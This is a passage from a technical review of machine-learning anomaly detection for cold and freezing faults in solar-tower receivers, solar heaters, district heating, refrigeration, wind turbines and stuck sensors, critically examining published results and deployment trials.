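The lead of almost 5 points at plant A is more convincing, but the standard error of 0.2 points probably understates the uncertainty. In a separate test of sequence lengths, DensityAD used 30 earlier images, as in the main comparison, and scored 92.89% at plant A. The standard errors also don't account for chance in which days and incidents ended up in the test set.

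DensityAD is fast enough to use in practice. Like ForecastAD, it took about an hour to train on plant A's images and needs about 0.2 seconds to score a new image.

### What else differed besides the score

Squared error is itself a simple likelihood score. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with the same variance σ² at every pixel, then

−log *p*(*x* | *c*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / (2σ²) + constant

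and both scores rank all images in the same order. DensityAD can represent more than this bell curve allows. Its distribution can have two peaks, and it can account for pixels that vary more than others or that rise and fall together. Any of these could explain better results, so the higher AUROC doesn't show that the two-peak problem was what held ForecastAD back. A forecaster with a separate variance for each pixel would be a useful comparison. If it did as well as DensityAD, the second peak could hardly matter much.

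The detectors also used different image sizes. The team shrank DensityAD's images to 64 by 64 pixels to keep training stable, while ForecastAD's published setup uses 256 by 256. Plant A's original images are 608 pixels wide, so each pixel column covers 9.5 original columns in DensityAD and 2.4 in ForecastAD. Shrinking should do little harm when a receiver is evenly cold, and may even help by removing irrelevant detail, but it can make the narrow vertical streak of a blocked tube fainter.

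The team checked 1,000 images for lost detail using a similarity index, on which 1 means identical. The small images scored 0.9999, but images of only 16 by 16 pixels, in which each column covers 38 original columns, still scored 0.9994. The index barely changes even at that size, so a high score can't rule out the loss of a streak.

Labelled faults also influenced DensityAD's training, because the team chose when to stop it using the AUPR on a validation set of normal and anomalous images. The other detectors followed their own published procedures. The training images were unlabelled, which may have put ForecastAD at a disadvantage compared with 2024, when it learned from checked normal images.

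For the cold receiver at noon, the choice of context matters most. DensityAD's final version leaves out the time since the start of operation because the AUROC was higher without it, by 0.3 points at plant A and 1 point at plant B. The model must then infer the time of day from the previous 30 images, which cover at most two and a half hours. Even with a single earlier image, its AUROC reached 92.5% at plant A and 91.4% at plant B, so most of the benefit of context seems to come from the most recent earlier image. That image is little help once the receiver has been cold for an hour.

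Neither the paper nor its supplement reports DensityAD's results separately for images from the start and end of the day. DensityAD's lead could come entirely from the middle of the day, when the 2024 detectors already did well. The results support DensityAD as a detector for these two plants, but they don't establish that a likelihood score catches the faults in cold receivers that reconstruction error misses.

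### When faults get a high likelihood

Flows have a known weakness with images. A flow trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, tends to assign a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 6.4% for Glow at detecting the house numbers as anomalies. DensityAD uses the same type of flow as Glow.

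Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal with a formula from earlier work. Let *P* be the distribution of normal images, *Q* that of anomalies and *p* the model. Then

average log *p* over *P* − average log *p* over *Q* = KL(*Q*‖*p*) − KL(*P*‖*p*) + H(*Q*) − H(*P*)

The KL terms measure how badly the model describes each kind of image, and the entropy H measures how varied the images are. If the model fits the normal data perfectly, KL(*P*‖*p*) is 0. KL(*Q*‖*p*) is never negative, so it helps the detector. But if the anomalies vary much less than the normal images, H(*Q*) − H(*P*) is negative and can outweigh KL(*Q*‖*p*).

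Suppose each pixel of a normal receiver image varies independently around its expected temperature with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and a fault reduces this to 1 degree. The KL term is 0.318 per pixel and the entropy difference is −0.693, for a sum of −0.375. A faulty image of 4,096 pixels therefore has a log-likelihood that is on average 1,536 higher than a normal image's. The log-likelihoods of normal images have a standard deviation of only about 45, so a perfect model would rank practically every faulty image as more normal than every healthy one.

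An evenly cold receiver could be a fault of this kind. Kim and Yoon note that turning images into a single constant shade can make the reversal worse. DensityAD's use of earlier images as context gives some protection against a sudden fault, but once those images are cold too, an unusually smooth image may get an especially high likelihood.

The review *Machine Learning* (2025) relates the problem to typicality. Most normal samples have a lower density than the peak of the distribution, so an anomaly closer to the peak has a higher likelihood than they do. One remedy is to treat unusually high likelihoods as suspicious too. One of the conventional threshold rules in Estievenart and colleagues' comparison does this by measuring how far a score is from the normal average in either direction.

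The same review warns that even perfect density estimation can't guarantee good detection. One reason is that a density depends on how engineers record the data. If a receiver's temperature is evenly spread between 300 and 550 °C, every temperature in that range has the same density. If engineers instead record the total heat the surface radiates, which is proportional to the fourth power of the absolute temperature, the density at the cold end is about three times that at the hot end, so a likelihood score ranks cold as more normal than hot even though the receiver hasn't changed.

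### Evidence from tables, features and simulated plants

Kim and colleagues argue that the reversal is rare in tabular data, where each sample is a list of separate measurements. They tested a simple flow on 47 tabular datasets, and its average AUROC of 85.75% was the highest of 14 methods. They attribute this to tabular data having fewer measurements per sample (under 100 in most datasets) and weaker correlations between them.

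The strict definition of a reversal makes reversals look rarer. Most of the competing detectors must do better than the flow, and every one that does must lead by more than a set margin, so a single detector with a tiny lead is enough to rule out a reversal. On one dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 50%, but this didn't count as a reversal because only 7 of 13 competitors did better, one of them by just 0.02 points. The high average AUROC is stronger evidence than the reversal count because it doesn't depend on the definition.

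By this reasoning, a likelihood score should suit a plant with a few dozen thermocouples better than one with a camera. DensityAD's images each have 4,096 values, more than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and neighbouring pixels on a receiver are closely related.

One way to avoid this problem is to extract features first. In Kim and colleagues' tests on five image collections, a pretrained network reduced each image to a list of features, and the flow then outperformed all six other neural detectors. CFlow, introduced in *CFLOW-AD*, also uses a pretrained encoder, but it did poorly on receiver images. In the 2024 experiment, after training on all segments, it had an AUROC of 77% on the full test set, while PatchCore reached 91% with pretrained features and no flow. On start and end images, Patra reports 43% for CFlow and 53% for FastFlow, the other flow-based detector.

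*Detecting Modeling Bias with Continuous Time Flow Models on Weak Lensing Maps* (Diao, Dai and Seljak, 2025) used density scores to find unusual maps in cosmology. A continuous-time flow applied to whole maps did significantly better than ordinary flows applied to either whole maps or extracted features.

Kim and Yoon propose a fix that needs no retraining. It uses features from a pretrained network to compare each test image with stored normal images, and adds more random noise to the test image the less it resembles them. The flow then scores the noisy image. The noise makes unfamiliar images more varied, which lowers their likelihood. The method put the likelihoods in the expected order on ten pairs of datasets.

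The method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise and no image. The similarity measure must therefore be what detects the anomalies, since it sets the noise strength. This wouldn't help detect a cold receiver at noon, because its image would closely resemble a stored morning image and get little noise.

DensityAD's high AUROCs rule out a general reversal at the two plants, but a reversal could still occur for particular faults. On simulated images, its AUROC was 88% for plant B but only 75% for plant A. The team attributes the lower figure to plant A's more varied images and to the smaller flow they used because they had fewer training images. DensityAD had generated the simulated images, so one might have expected a flow of the same kind to model them well.

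### Two thresholds and the option to abstain

Any anomaly score needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Estievenart and colleagues use two thresholds, λ(low) and λ(high). The detector labels an image normal if its score is at or below λ(low) and anomalous if its score is at or above λ(high). If the score falls between the two, the detector abstains and passes the image to an expert.

To choose the thresholds, the plant first picks a risk *R* to limit, such as the false-alarm rate, and a maximum α. It also sets δ, the acceptable probability that the method will choose thresholds that break the limit. The aim is

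P(*R* ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

The team extended a statistical procedure called Learn then Test to find suitable pairs of thresholds:

1. List many candidate pairs.
2. Measure the risk of each pair on labelled calibration images. Calculate a p-value, an upper limit on the probability of such a low measured risk if the true risk were above α.
3. Keep only pairs with a p-value of at most δ divided by the number of candidates. This correction is necessary because, among thousands of pairs, some will look safe by luck.
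4. From the pairs that remain, choose the one with the smallest sum of missed-fault rate, false-alarm rate and share of abstentions. If none remain, abstain on every image.

The team set α and δ to 0.1, which gives at least a 90% chance of choosing thresholds with a true false-alarm rate of no more than 10%.

A pair of thresholds that raises no false alarms on *n* independent normal images has a p-value of (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1 and a single candidate pair, 22 images without a false alarm would be enough. If each threshold can take 100 values, there are 5,050 pairs with λ(low) no higher than λ(high), and correcting for that many candidates raises the requirement to 103 images. Limiting the false-alarm rate to 1% instead of 10% would raise it to 1,078.

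In tests at both plants, the method kept the false-alarm rate within its limit. Conventional rules, such as choosing the threshold with the best F1 score on validation data, do not guarantee such a limit. With DensityAD's negative log-likelihood as the score, the method also achieved a high F1 score with few abstentions.

The team also used the method to keep the F1 score above 0.9, which was harder, as expected given the overlap between the scores. If half the images are faults, a 22% overlap limits the F1 score to about 0.90 at any single threshold, so guaranteeing 0.9 means abstaining on many of the doubtful images.

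Giving equal weight to missed faults, false alarms and abstentions in step 4 is also a value judgement. On a day with 300 images, a 1% abstention rate means an expert has three images to check. Raising the missed-fault rate by 1 percentage point may make no difference for months, but a missed fault could ruin a panel. Plants could set their own weights without losing the guarantee, which holds for every pair that passes step 3.

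### Conditions behind the guarantee

A 10% limit on the false-alarm rate allows 30 false alarms on a day with 300 normal images, which is far too many for most control rooms. The limit applies only to the average, so a detector could meet it while flagging every image from the start and end segments, provided those segments contain no more than 30 images.

The calculation treats the calibration images as independent samples from the same conditions as future images. But 1,000 images taken over a few days contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones. Calibration data from summer may not represent winter, and a change in the camera or operating routine could also invalidate the thresholds.

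To save data, the team also departed from the theory by using the same images for calibration and for deciding when to stop training. The guarantee requires calibration data that played no part in fitting the model, so strictly speaking it does not cover these results. A separate calibration set would solve this but would require more labelled images.

Normal images are enough if a plant only wants to limit the false-alarm rate, and Patra cites related methods that use only those. But a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies this limit. A plant needs labelled faults to limit missed faults or guarantee an F1 score, and step 4 uses them in every case. The method therefore needs more than normal images, and Patra acknowledges that collecting the labels is often costly or infeasible.

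Even with labelled faults, a guarantee on missed faults applies only to the mix of faults in the calibration set. Suppose the set contains 90 stalled warm-ups, all detected, and 10 blocked tubes, all missed. The missed-fault rate is 10%. If blocked tubes make up half the faults the following year, the rate rises to 50% with the same detector. The calculation leaves out any type of fault that is absent from the calibration set.

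That may include the longest low-temperature faults. Patra refers to the 2024 labelling procedure for the labels in this experiment. If the team again removed days when the receiver stayed cold, neither DensityAD's AUROC nor the guarantee applies to such days.

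## Field records of icing, frost and frozen instruments in other equipment

Home solar heaters, district heating, refrigeration systems and wind turbines also have low-temperature and freezing faults. Some of their records, unlike the 2024 solar-plant test, include faults that lasted for months. Several of these faults look like normal operation on a winter day, much as a cold receiver at noon looks like a normal receiver in the morning.

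### Solar heaters that stop and look idle

In a home solar heater, a pump carries heat from a sunlit collector to a water tank. Ebmeier, Ludwig and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions*, analysed 39,878 days of minute-by-minute records from 83 such systems. Each sample covered one day and included five temperatures, the flow rate and the control signals for the pump and frost protection. The team trained only on normal days from 30 systems and tested on 44 others.

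Their variational autoencoder outputs an expected value μ and a variance σ² for each sensor and minute. The anomaly score adds up this term over the day, leaving out a constant:

½ (log σ² + (*x* − μ)²/σ²)

A 10-degree deviation from a collector's expected temperature raises the term by 12.5 when σ is 2 degrees but by only 0.2 when σ is 15 degrees. This matters because collector temperatures vary far more on some days than on others. When the team scored the same trained models by plain squared error instead, the F1 score, averaged over systems, fell from 0.46 to 0.33. A single peak of varying width therefore gave a large gain, without the second peak that DensityAD can represent. However, a fault gets a lower score when the model predicts large variations. The team found no fault hidden this way, but they had not reviewed every day.

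At the best threshold, the detector found 3,060 of 4,265 fault days and missed 1,205, or 28%. It raised false alarms on 597 of 21,231 normal days, or 2.8%. PCA did nearly as well once the team had scaled each error by its usual size, missing 1,351 fault days and raising 473 false alarms.

Some of the missed faults pose the same problem as the cold receiver. A system that has shut down because of a fault looks like one that is idle for a good reason, and the autoencoder reconstructs it accurately. Ebmeier and colleagues note that only inconsistencies with the context can reveal such a fault. Using a whole day as the sample provides some context, since a hot collector next to a motionless pump would look wrong, but a dark winter day may contain no such inconsistency. The controller can also cause these shutdowns, because it turns the system off after detecting certain faults. The records do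 not give the type of each fault, so nobody can tell how many of the 1,205 missed days were shutdowns, or how many involved cold.

The detector helped uncover a fault in one home that the built-in rules had missed for more than 600 days. Training on other homes helps with such long faults, because even one that lasts for years can't become part of the detector's normal data.

The label corrections probably inflate the result. About half of the fault days in the test were labelled fault-free until two of the manufacturer's engineers reviewed them. The team had used early versions of the autoencoder and the scaled PCA to choose which days the engineers checked, so faults that these methods miss were less likely to get a corrected label. With the original labels, the average F1 score was 0.30, although those labels were clearly wrong about the 600-day fault.

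A few homes also count heavily in the total number of fault days. One system accounts for 1,042 of the corrected days, almost a quarter of all fault days in the test. The average F1 score of 0.46, which counts every home equally, is a better guide to what the owner of a new system could expect.

Setting a usable threshold did not require labelled faults. A threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on separate normal data gave an F1 score of 0.76 over all days, compared with 0.78 for the best threshold on the test data.

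### District heating, where a new season can look like a fault

A district-heating substation transfers heat from a city's hot-water network to a building. Roelofs, Guevara Bastidas and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations*, published records from 93 substations with 73 confirmed faults. Customers reported the faults, for example because they had no heat or hot water, so faults that only waste energy are mostly missing.

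For their own test, the team used 55 faults that a detector might notice in advance and 65 periods of normal operation. They trained a separate autoencoder for each case on that substation's earlier normal data, usually up to two years of it. The training data included no faults, but the team used the labelled cases to tune the models and the alarm rule and did not hold out a separate test set.

The detector raises an alarm when a counter reaches a limit. Every ten minutes, the counter rises by one if the reconstruction error is above the threshold and falls by one if it is not. During maintenance, a high error leaves it unchanged. For the preferred model, the limit was 12 for one manufacturer's equipment and 19 for the other's. A fault that keeps the error above the threshold therefore triggers an alarm after two hours or a little over three, respectively.

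The counter tolerates interruptions, unlike a rule that requires several high scores in a row. If a fault causes a high error in 60% of readings, the counter rises by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per reading on average and reaches 12 after about ten hours. If the fault shows up in only 40% of readings, spread evenly over the day, the counter keeps falling back and may never reach the limit.

The preferred model, which also received the hour and the day of the week, detected 60% of the faults before the customer reported them, on average 3.9 days earlier. The version without these time inputs detected 51%, though part of the difference comes from the higher alarm limits the team chose for it.

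Some of the detected faults involved low temperatures. In one building, someone had left the hot-water controller in night mode, and the target temperature dropped from 65 to 10 °C. In another, a faulty pump stopped a storage tank from recharging properly, and the temperature at the top of the tank fell and did not recover. The autoencoder could not reproduce either drop. A fault that dates from the installation, such as an outdoor thermometer in the wrong place, is harder to find because the training data contain it as normal behaviour.

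The team also tried adding the day of the year, which should help a model tell a cold January from a cold June. This version detected 75% of the faults, but Roelofs and colleagues do not trust the improvement. For one manufacturer's substations, the fault cases had an average of 310 days of training data, compared with 704 for the normal cases. A model trained on less than a year of data may raise an alarm just because a new season has begun, and in this test that alarm would often have counted as a detected fault.

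A pressure regulator failed in April at a substation with a short training record. The counter rose for all three models before the customer called. After the repair, it fell for the two models that did not use the day of the year as an input but kept rising for the third, probably in response to spring.

False alarms would make up a larger share of alarms in service than they did in the test. A precision of 92% implies about three false alarms in 65 normal weeks. At that rate, a utility with 93 substations would get roughly four false alarms a week. Its customers would report two to three incidents a week, of which the detector might catch one or two. Most alarms would then be false, although this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three false alarms.

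### Simulating a normal year

If the records do not cover every season, engineers can simulate the rest. Castellani, Schmitt and Squartini (2020) did this in *Real-World Anomaly Detection by using Digital Twin Systems and Weakly-Supervised Learning* for a unit that burns natural gas to supply a company site with heat and electricity. They fed the measured weather and the site's power demand into a digital twin, a simulation of the unit, to produce a full year of normal operation. When the real unit was working properly, the simulated energy output differed from the real one by about 2%.

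The real records ran from November 2017 to February 2019 and contained 100 failures. Some were sensor failures that produced a flat line, which the team considered easy to detect. The harder cases were combinations of plausible readings, such as a unit producing no heat or electricity in cold weather. An idle unit is normal in warm weather, so the detector needs the outdoor temperature as context. Without it, the AUPR of most detectors dropped from around 80% to around 30%, not far above the chance level of about 20%.

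The team summarised each 24-hour window by the mean and standard deviation of a few measurements. They trained some detectors on normal data alone and gave others ten labelled faulty windows as well. The best of these was a Siamese autoencoder, which trains on pairs of windows. It moves the compressed values of two normal windows closer together and those of a normal and a faulty window further apart. The AUPRs were:

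| Detector | Labelled faulty windows | Trained on the simulated year | Trained on real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0 | 84.2% | 61.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0 | 80.7% | 26.0% |
| Ordinary neural classifier | 10 | 73.2% | 71.1% |
| Siamese autoencoder | 10 | 87.2% | 75.6% |

The simulated year improved the autoencoder's results far more than the ten labelled windows then added. Much of that gain probably came from training on data without faults, because the real records were unlabelled and about a fifth of their windows were faulty. The real records also already covered more than a year, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of missing seasons. The experiment is good evidence that a simulation can replace clean normal records, but weaker evidence that it can supply a season nobody has recorded.

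The benefit of the labelled windows may also be somewhat overstated. Windows started an hour apart, so neighbours shared 23 of their 24 hours. The team picked the ten labelled faulty windows at random, so some test windows were probably near-copies of them. Even so, the best detector raised false alarms on about 9% of normal windows, compared with 12% for the plain autoencoder. Some of these false alarms were due to the threshold, which flagged a quarter of all windows when only a fifth were faulty.

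### Refrigeration

Simple rules have been hard to outperform in refrigeration. Holly, Heel and colleagues (2022), in *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems*, used 18 months of records from a cooling system with 34 sensors. They divided the last eight months into four blocks and tested an LSTM autoencoder on each block after training it on the other three. They do not say that they removed faults from the training blocks.

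The labels came from limits that experts had set for each signal. A ten-minute window counted as anomalous if at least ten signals were outside their limits throughout, with some smoothing afterwards. The autoencoder found 49% of these windows with a precision of 66%, for an F1 score of 0.56. These scores measure agreement with the experts' limits, so some of the missed windows may not have been real faults. The autoencoder and the experts' limits both detected the main anomaly, which also appeared in the plant's log, but the limits detected it earlier.

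Adding the first ten months to the training data covered most of the missing seasons, but the F1 score fell slightly, to 0.53. The early records were sparser, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

*Fault detection in ultra-low temperature freezers* (D'Ettorre, 2024) applies a method that needs no trained model to data from 53 freezers for biological samples, which must stay between −60 and −86 °C. The anomaly score for each compressor cycle is the distance between its temperature curve and the most similar curve elsewhere in the record. Compared with the logged alarms, the method's accuracy was 95% but its precision was only 55%. High accuracy is easy to achieve when alarms are rare, and the results do not include the share of alarms that the method missed.

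A slow fault could be hard to detect with this method. If frost builds up over weeks, each cycle looks much like the one before it, so the distance to the nearest match stays small. The distance can also be small for a fault that occurs twice in the same way, because each occurrence matches the other.

In *Real-time temperature anomaly detection in vaccine refrigeration systems using deep learning*, Harrabi, Hamdi and colleagues report 92% accuracy for an autoencoder small enough to run on a cheap microcontroller. They describe it as learning normal temperatures, but half of the 12,096 readings in their training set were abnormal. The anomalies were simulated, and the examples shown are sudden spikes and drops. The result is therefore weak evidence for normal-only training and gives little indication of how well the autoencoder detects slow warming or cooling.

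### Ice on wind-turbine blades

Ice makes a turbine blade less aerodynamic, so the turbine produces less power than it should at a given wind speed. Each reading can remain plausible on its own while the relation between the readings changes. In *WaveletAE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether an autoencoder could detect this change in 26 standard measurements from three turbines.

They cut the records into pieces of about an hour and trained the autoencoder on 671 normal pieces. They then trained a second version that also learned from 550 pieces with ice and had an extra output for the probability of icing. Converted into counts, the published results are:

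| Method | Icing found (of 139) | False alarms (of 169) | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on normal data only | 137 | 154 | 47% | 0.64 |
| Trained with labelled icing | 120 | 20 | 86% | 0.86 |
| Flagging every piece | 139 | 169 | 45% | 0.62 |

Training on normal data only gave a recall of 98.6%, but the detector also flagged 91% of the normal pieces, which made it barely better than flagging every piece. Training with labelled icing reduced the false alarms from 154 to 20, but the detector then missed 19 icing pieces instead of two.

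The reconstruction error may still have contained useful information. The team set the threshold at 1.5 times the average training error, and a higher threshold might have given a better balance. They do not report an AUROC.

The icing sample was also smaller than it looks. To get more examples, the team cut overlapping pieces that started 112 seconds apart, so the 139 icing pieces in the test could come from as little as five hours of icing.

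Labelled icing data from one turbine may be less useful for detecting ice on another. Jiang and Jin (2021), in *Intelligent Icing Detection Model of Wind Turbine Blades Based on SCADA data*, trained one network on normal samples and another on icing samples, then combined their outputs in a classifier. The detector did worse on a different turbine, and it had more trouble recognising ice than normal operation. They attribute this to differences in weather, load and the turbines themselves.

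### Readings that stop changing

A sensor frozen at one value can get a lower anomaly score than a healthy one. Suppose a heating system's supply temperature normally changes by about 1 °C between readings, and a simple forecaster predicts that each reading will equal the last. The squared error for a healthy sensor is about 1. If the sensor sticks at 60 °C, the error drops to 0 and stays there while the real temperature falls.

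A second sensor can expose the failure. If the return temperature is normally 20 degrees below the supply temperature and the two rise and fall together, PCA with one component gives an error of half the squared mismatch:

| Time | True supply (°C) | Supply reading (°C) | Return reading (°C) | Forecasting error | PCA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor sticks | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| One hour later | 50 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
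| Two hours later | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 200 |

The PCA error does not indicate a fault until the plant changes. It also stays at 0 if both readings freeze together, for instance because the device recording them has stopped updating.

A stuck thermometer's error starts small and grows as the true temperature moves away from the stuck reading, so a model that tolerates small mismatches will take longer to detect it. Baranwal, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection of Correlated Sensor Data*, altered the readings of one of four neighbouring thermometers and measured how far its compressed signal moved from those of the other three. Adding 5 to the readings had a clear effect with PCA but little consistent effect with an autoencoder, while adding 40 had a clear effect with both. They did not test stuck readings.

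A stuck sensor is easy to detect if its value is implausible. In one of Ebmeier and colleagues' solar heaters, an electrical problem locked a temperature sensor at a value outside its normal range, and the pump ran continuously. That day's anomaly score was 16.75, compared with −2.56 for a normal day in the same system. A sensor stuck at an ordinary value would give a much weaker signal.

Checking directly for a lack of variation is often better. The rule can be as simple as raising an alarm when the last 12 readings are identical:

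max(*x*ₜ₋₁₁, …, *x*ₜ) − min(*x*ₜ₋₁₁, …, *x*ₜ) = 0

If each reading from a healthy sensor has a one-in-five chance of matching the previous one, independently of earlier matches, the chance of 12 identical readings in a row is 0.2¹¹, or about one in 50 million. Checking for such runs needs no second sensor and works even while the plant is steady. Castellani and colleagues may have found flat lines easy to detect because their inputs included each measurement's standard deviation over a day, which is 0 for a stuck sensor.

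The rule can raise false alarms because some healthy signals stay constant for hours, such as the flow through a pump that is switched off or a slowly changing temperature recorded in whole degrees. Engineers can avoid most of these alarms by applying the check only to signals that should be varying at the time. The rule also misses a failed sensor whose electronics still add a little noise. Requiring a minimum standard deviation works better in that case than testing for identical values.

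The check has to use the raw data, because common ways of filling gaps can hide a dead sensor or look like a stuck one. Holly and colleagues replaced missing values with the last known reading, which creates flat stretches in the training data that the model may learn as normal. Roelofs and colleagues used the sensor's average from the training data, so a sensor that stops transmitting appears to report an ordinary value.

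They also dropped every signal that was constant throughout training. Such a signal has no variation to learn from, but it may still matter later. If a valve stayed closed throughout training, the detector would not receive that valve's signal when the valve later opened.

### The shutdown at South Texas

A false reading caused by cold weather can stop a large power plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for February 15, 2021* (2021) records that Unit 1 of the South Texas nuclear plant shut down automatically at 5:26 that morning. The water level in its steam generators had dropped because two of the pumps that supply them had stopped. The report gives the cause as unknown.

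The operator later blamed a cold-weather failure of the pressure sensing lines to these pumps, according to World Nuclear News' *USA to hold inquiry into cold-weather operations*. A sensing line is a thin pipe that connects an instrument to the equipment whose pressure it measures. The operator's statement, quoted in Atomic Insights' *South Texas Project Unit 1 tripped at 0537 on Feb 15, 2021* (2021), said the failure caused a false signal that tripped the pump. The safety systems worked as designed, and S&P Global (2021) reported that the unit reconnected to the grid on the evening of 17 February.

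Water in a sensing line hardly moves, so it can freeze while water in the main pipes keeps flowing. A plug of ice can cut off the instrument and hold its reading constant, or the expanding ice can push the reading up. The public accounts do not mention ice or describe the false signal, so we cannot tell from them whether this was a frozen reading in the strict sense.

The incident is evidence of the hazard, but it did not test an anomaly detector. A detector could have helped only if the reading had gone wrong some time before the pump tripped, and whether it had is unclear from the accounts. If the false signal tripped the pump within seconds, even a perfect anomaly score would have come too late. Only protecting the line from the cold, or checking the signal against another instrument before stopping the pump, could then have kept the unit running.

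## Results over months of use at working plants

Researchers test detectors on past days that they select, but a detector in service has to handle whatever weather, repairs and wear the following months bring. The Mons group has published results from months of service for both of its solar-plant detectors, ForecastAD and DensityAD.

### Five months of ForecastAD

Patra and colleagues ran ForecastAD, which predicts each thermal image from the previous 30 and their times, on five months of new data from a working plant. They labelled 8,373 images normal and 1,321 abnormal by applying a set of rules and then reviewing the results with plant experts. The scores were:

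| Month | AUROC, middle | AUROC, start and end | AUROC, all | AUPR, middle | AUPR, start and end | AUPR, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 71% | 89% | 66% | 17% | 62% |
| 2 | 86% | 94% | 85% | 82% | 70% | 79% |
| 3 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 91% | 19% | 87% |
| 4 | 91% | – | 91% | 75% | – | 63% |
| 5 | 85% | – | 85% | 60% | – | 57% |
| Overall | 88% | 81% | 88% | 72% | 25% | 69% |

The dashes mark months without any labelled faults in the start and end segments, where neither measure can be calculated.

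The overall AUROC fell from 92.5% in the earlier test to 88%. The AUPR fell much further, from 93% to 69%, but faults made up only 14% of these images, compared with half of those in the earlier test. The monthly scores do not show the steady decline that might occur if the receiver or camera were slowly drifting away from the training data. Five months is too short to show how the detector would perform in every season.

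In the start and end segments, the AUROC was almost the same in months 2 and 3, but the AUPR fell from 70% to 19%. Faults in these segments were probably much rarer in month 3, so that month's AUROC of 93% may depend on one or two incidents.

Months 4 and 5 provide some evidence on the cold receiver at noon. All their labelled faults were in the middle segment, so including the start and end images added only normal images. The AUROC stayed at 91% in month 4 and 85% in month 5. ForecastAD therefore ranked midday faults above healthy morning and evening images about as reliably as above healthy midday ones, although rounding could hide some difference. The number of cold receivers among these faults is unknown. The AUPR fell in both months because the extra normal images made faults a smaller share of the total.

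An AUROC of 88% means that, on average, about 1,000 of the 8,373 normal images score higher than a given fault. Patra and colleagues do not report how many alarms the detector would have raised at a fixed threshold, so the results don't show how much work it would have created for the plant's staff.

### Images and faults missing from the count

The 9,694 labelled images average about 65 a day over five months. A camera that takes an image every one to five minutes produces 120 to 600 in a ten-hour day. Either the plant was idle for much of the time or the evaluation left out many images.

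The team did remove some images on purpose. They found that some faulty images had been labelled normal, and that these errors made the measured performance significantly worse. To clean the data, they took ForecastAD's summary *c*ᵢ of the images preceding each supposedly normal image and calculated its distance to the closest summary in the training data:

ξᵢ = minⱼ ‖*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ‖

They then discarded every image whose distance exceeded a threshold. This probably removed many wrong labels, but it would also remove healthy images from a plant whose normal operation had changed since training. Those images are the most likely to cause false alarms, and a long trial is partly meant to show how common they are. Any real faults among the discarded images also went uncounted. Relabelling the images instead would have shown whether the detector caught those faults. Patra and colleagues do not say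 how many images they discarded.

Faults that nobody labels distort the results too. Suppose the rules and experts identify 100 faulty images in a month and overlook another 50. If the detector flags 80 of the identified images and 10 of the overlooked ones, its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall is 90 out of 150, or 60%. The ten correct alarms on unlabelled faults also count as false alarms.

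Rules can miss whole types of fault. For example, the rules from the 2024 experiment can miss a receiver that is evenly cold across the middle segment, because its images differ little from one another. If the deployment used the same rules, only the expert review could have caught a day with this fault. Repair records would be a useful extra check because they don't depend on how an image looks.

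### False alarms and transfer between two solar plants

Estievenart and colleagues ran DensityAD, which scores images by likelihood, on five months of data from plant A and six from plant B. They used its two thresholds to limit the false-alarm rate, which stayed under control at both plants. The detector rarely passed a doubtful image to an expert. Of the scores they compared, the negative log-likelihood gave the most consistent results.

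The statistical guarantee assumes that new images resemble the calibration images. Months of new data test that assumption, so the result is more reassuring than the guarantee alone, but it doesn't show how many faults the detector missed.

Estievenart and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained at one plant would work at the other. It did worse there, and training on data from both plants brought no improvement. They conclude that what a model learns from one tower does not carry over well to another.

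Salt flows from right to left in plant A's images and from left to right in plant B's, so their normal temperature gradients are mirror images. Flipping one plant's images before training would be an easy way to find out how much of the loss this causes. The receivers presumably differ in other ways too. Until someone solves the problem, a new plant will have to collect its own images before it can rely on a detector.

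### Faults that develop slowly

Freezing and low-temperature faults are too rare at solar plants to compare many detectors on them. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, used a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich, where experimenters could cause faults deliberately and record when each began. The team recorded the plant's 34 sensors and actuators every 30 seconds. Faults included clogging, overheating, broken instruments and operating errors.

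The team tested 30 detectors, 26 of them based on deep learning, on three datasets. One came from runs with water, one from separating butanol and water, and one from purifying poly(oxymethylene) ethers (OME). The last column of this table gives the ordinary F1 score of an alarm that is always on:

| Data | Share of faults in test | Average F1 | Best F1 | F1 of a permanent alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
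| Water | 25% | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| OME | 36% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The average detector was apparently not much more useful than a permanent alarm. This comparison is only rough, because the team's version of the F1 score measures how well alarm periods overlap with fault periods and penalises one long alarm that covers several faults. The average AUPR supports the same conclusion, since it was 36% and faults made up 34% of the test data on average.

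The same kinds of detectors had an average F1 score of 0.86 on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used for decades. Faults in that simulation are sudden and last for the whole run, which makes them easy to find. Hartung and colleagues cite a study in which even an untrained LSTM autoencoder scored above 0.93 on the simulation.

They attribute the lower scores at the real plant to sensor noise, gradual faults and automatic control. The noise was 5 to 20 times as strong as in the simulation. A slow fault starts within the normal range, and the controllers then counteract it. If a controller keeps a temperature constant by adding more heat, the temperature reading stays normal and only the heating power reveals the fault. A detector therefore needs the controller's actions among its inputs. It also needs time, because faults in this plant develop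 over 10 to 60 minutes, but waiting for clearer evidence delays the alarm.

Between 4% and 24% of the training data were anomalous, so the experiment does not test strict normal-only training. The team also removed all start-ups and shutdowns, which would be the hardest periods to leave out at a solar plant. They note that severe equipment failures are too dangerous to reproduce, so even a plant where faults are caused deliberately provides no examples of the worst ones.

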